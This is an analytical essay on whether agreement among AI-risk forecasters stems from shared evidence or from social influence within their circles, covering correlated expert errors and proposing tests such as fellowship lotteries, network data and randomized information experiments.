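People often join a social circle because they already agree with it. Someone who is convinced by the arguments for very large effects has a good reason to look for a job in AI safety, where they will meet others who did the same. Their friendships are then a result of their belief. A survey of the field is still misleading, because it misses the people who read the same arguments, weren't convinced, and went to work on something else.

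Showing where a belief came from does not show that it is false. One commenter on the 2022 forum post remembered asking more than a dozen people, around 2018, why they thought AI would soon reach a certain milestone. Most said that smart people they trusted had told them. The commenter traced the prediction back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions therefore amounted to about one independent opinion, but the prediction came true about a year later.

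Sceptics also belong to social circles. Superforecasters meet through tournaments and take pride in similar habits, such as starting a forecast from how often similar things have happened before. Computer scientists depend on their own employers and funders. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the researchers Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science journals and conferences will publish. People can also move away from a view because of who holds it. A commenter on the 2022 post warned that AI safety researchers might react to a well-known critic by becoming more confident that AGI is near.

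One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's project summary argued that people worried about AI have more reason to be biased than superforecasters do. If the worried people are right, the reader said, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. The argument has some merit, but it is a guess about motives, and the reader accepted that superforecasters may have biases too.

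Temperament could also produce agreement without shared evidence or social contact. The institute noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, which may mean they are more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried participants are more open to new experiences. Each side had just 11 people, so these are only ideas for further research.

Past studies of expert judgment are somewhat reassuring. Cooke and colleagues report that Kevin Wilson examined dependence between experts in classical-model studies from before 2006 and found few experts whose errors were highly correlated.

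But even a small correlation matters in a large group. At 0.1, 272 experts are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. The 49 classical-model studies since 2006 had only about 11 experts each, so the same correlation would still leave the equivalent of 5.5 independent experts. Their calibration questions also had answers that the analyst could look up, often in fields with plenty of data. Long-range AI forecasts rely on a few trends and theoretical arguments that nearly everyone has seen, which should make shared errors more likely.

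Forecasters made shared errors on the few AI questions that have been resolved. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on all four AI questions with published comparisons. The two groups have fairly different social circles, so their shared mistake probably came more from shared evidence, such as slower progress in the past, than from copying each other. But a single burst of progress could have caused all four misses, so together they provide little more evidence than one miss would.

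### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

| Test | Result that would suggest shared evidence | Result that would suggest social influence |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimates before people meet | Reading the arguments changes forecasts, even without new colleagues | Forecasts change only after people join the group |
| Fresh random samples | Outsiders who know the same facts give similar forecasts | Equally well-informed outsiders give different forecasts |
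| Network data | Forecasts follow what people have read | Forecasts follow those of close colleagues, even when their reading differs |
| Errors on resolved questions | Errors are as strongly correlated between circles as within them | Errors are more strongly correlated within circles |
| Predictions of peers' answers | People agree with their peers even when they misjudge what those peers think | People's forecasts follow what they believe their peers think |
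| New evidence | People with no contact change their forecasts in similar ways | People change their forecasts only after their colleagues do |

Researchers have done parts of most of these tests. Delphi and IDEA studies collect private answers before any discussion, which guards against conformity during the study but not against the influence of years of earlier contact. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety experts to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others. That may reduce deliberate deference, but they can't set aside an influence they haven't noticed.

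A stronger test would start before people enter the field. Suppose an AI safety fellowship has more good applicants than places and chooses among them by lottery. Researchers could record every applicant's forecast beforehand, then give the fellowship's reading list to some of those who weren't chosen. If the average forecast of catastrophe rose from 10% to 20% among the fellows and to 18% among those given only the reading list, but stayed at 10% among the rest, the arguments alone would explain most of the change. If the reading list hardly moved forecasts, the fellows' change would more likely come from the people they spent time with or the teaching.

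Karger's team invited some of its economists at random from long lists, and LEAP's recruiters also looked well beyond their own contacts. But most people ignore such invitations, so the final samples are far from random. A survey could pay a small random group enough to get nearly all of them to reply, and compare their answers with the volunteers'.

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, maps who collaborates with whom in AI safety publications, and the deference survey recorded whom people rely on. To test for influence, researchers would need to link data like these to forecasts collected at several dates. Similar forecasts among co-authors wouldn't be enough, because people may choose co-authors who already agree with them. The case for influence would be stronger if one person's forecast regularly changed soon after a co-author's did, with no new evidence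 in between.

Correlated errors may be the easiest to study, because the forecasts already exist. For a large panel, $r$ is roughly the squared error of the average forecast divided by the average squared error of individual forecasts, with both averaged over many questions. If individuals' squared errors average 100 and the panel's average forecast has a squared error of 10, $r$ is about 0.1. Analysts could start with the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, and LEAP is adding more. They could compare $r$ among people who share an employer or funder with $r$ among people who don't. They would need questions on many subjects, and a low correlation in forecasts of next year's benchmarks wouldn't guarantee a low one in forecasts of the world in 2050.

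Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted each other's answers, but the aim was to reward accuracy, not to detect conformity. In a more informal attempt on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, users guessed what AI safety researchers would say about the risk. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the survey's author, who worked at a research institute known for its pessimism about AI, suggested that the forum discussion might have influenced some respondents, or that they might have wanted to please him. Future surveys should keep such predictions private until everyone has answered.

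Field's experiment used short reading passages to test how people respond to arguments, but it didn't test how they respond to colleagues' opinions. Researchers could test both by randomly dividing a panel into three groups. One group would see a new result about AI, another would learn only that most of their colleagues had raised their forecasts, and the third would see neither. Comparing how the groups' forecasts changed would show how much each kind of information affects them.

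METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress had doubled in speed could serve as a natural experiment for this test. The six forecasters who brought their dates forward in November 2026 work together, so their agreement about what the estimate means counts for little more than one opinion. LEAP could ask its experts whether and when they read the estimate, and whether they knew how others had reacted. If people who read it without knowing anyone else's reaction also brought their dates forward, the evidence itself would be the more likely cause of the change.
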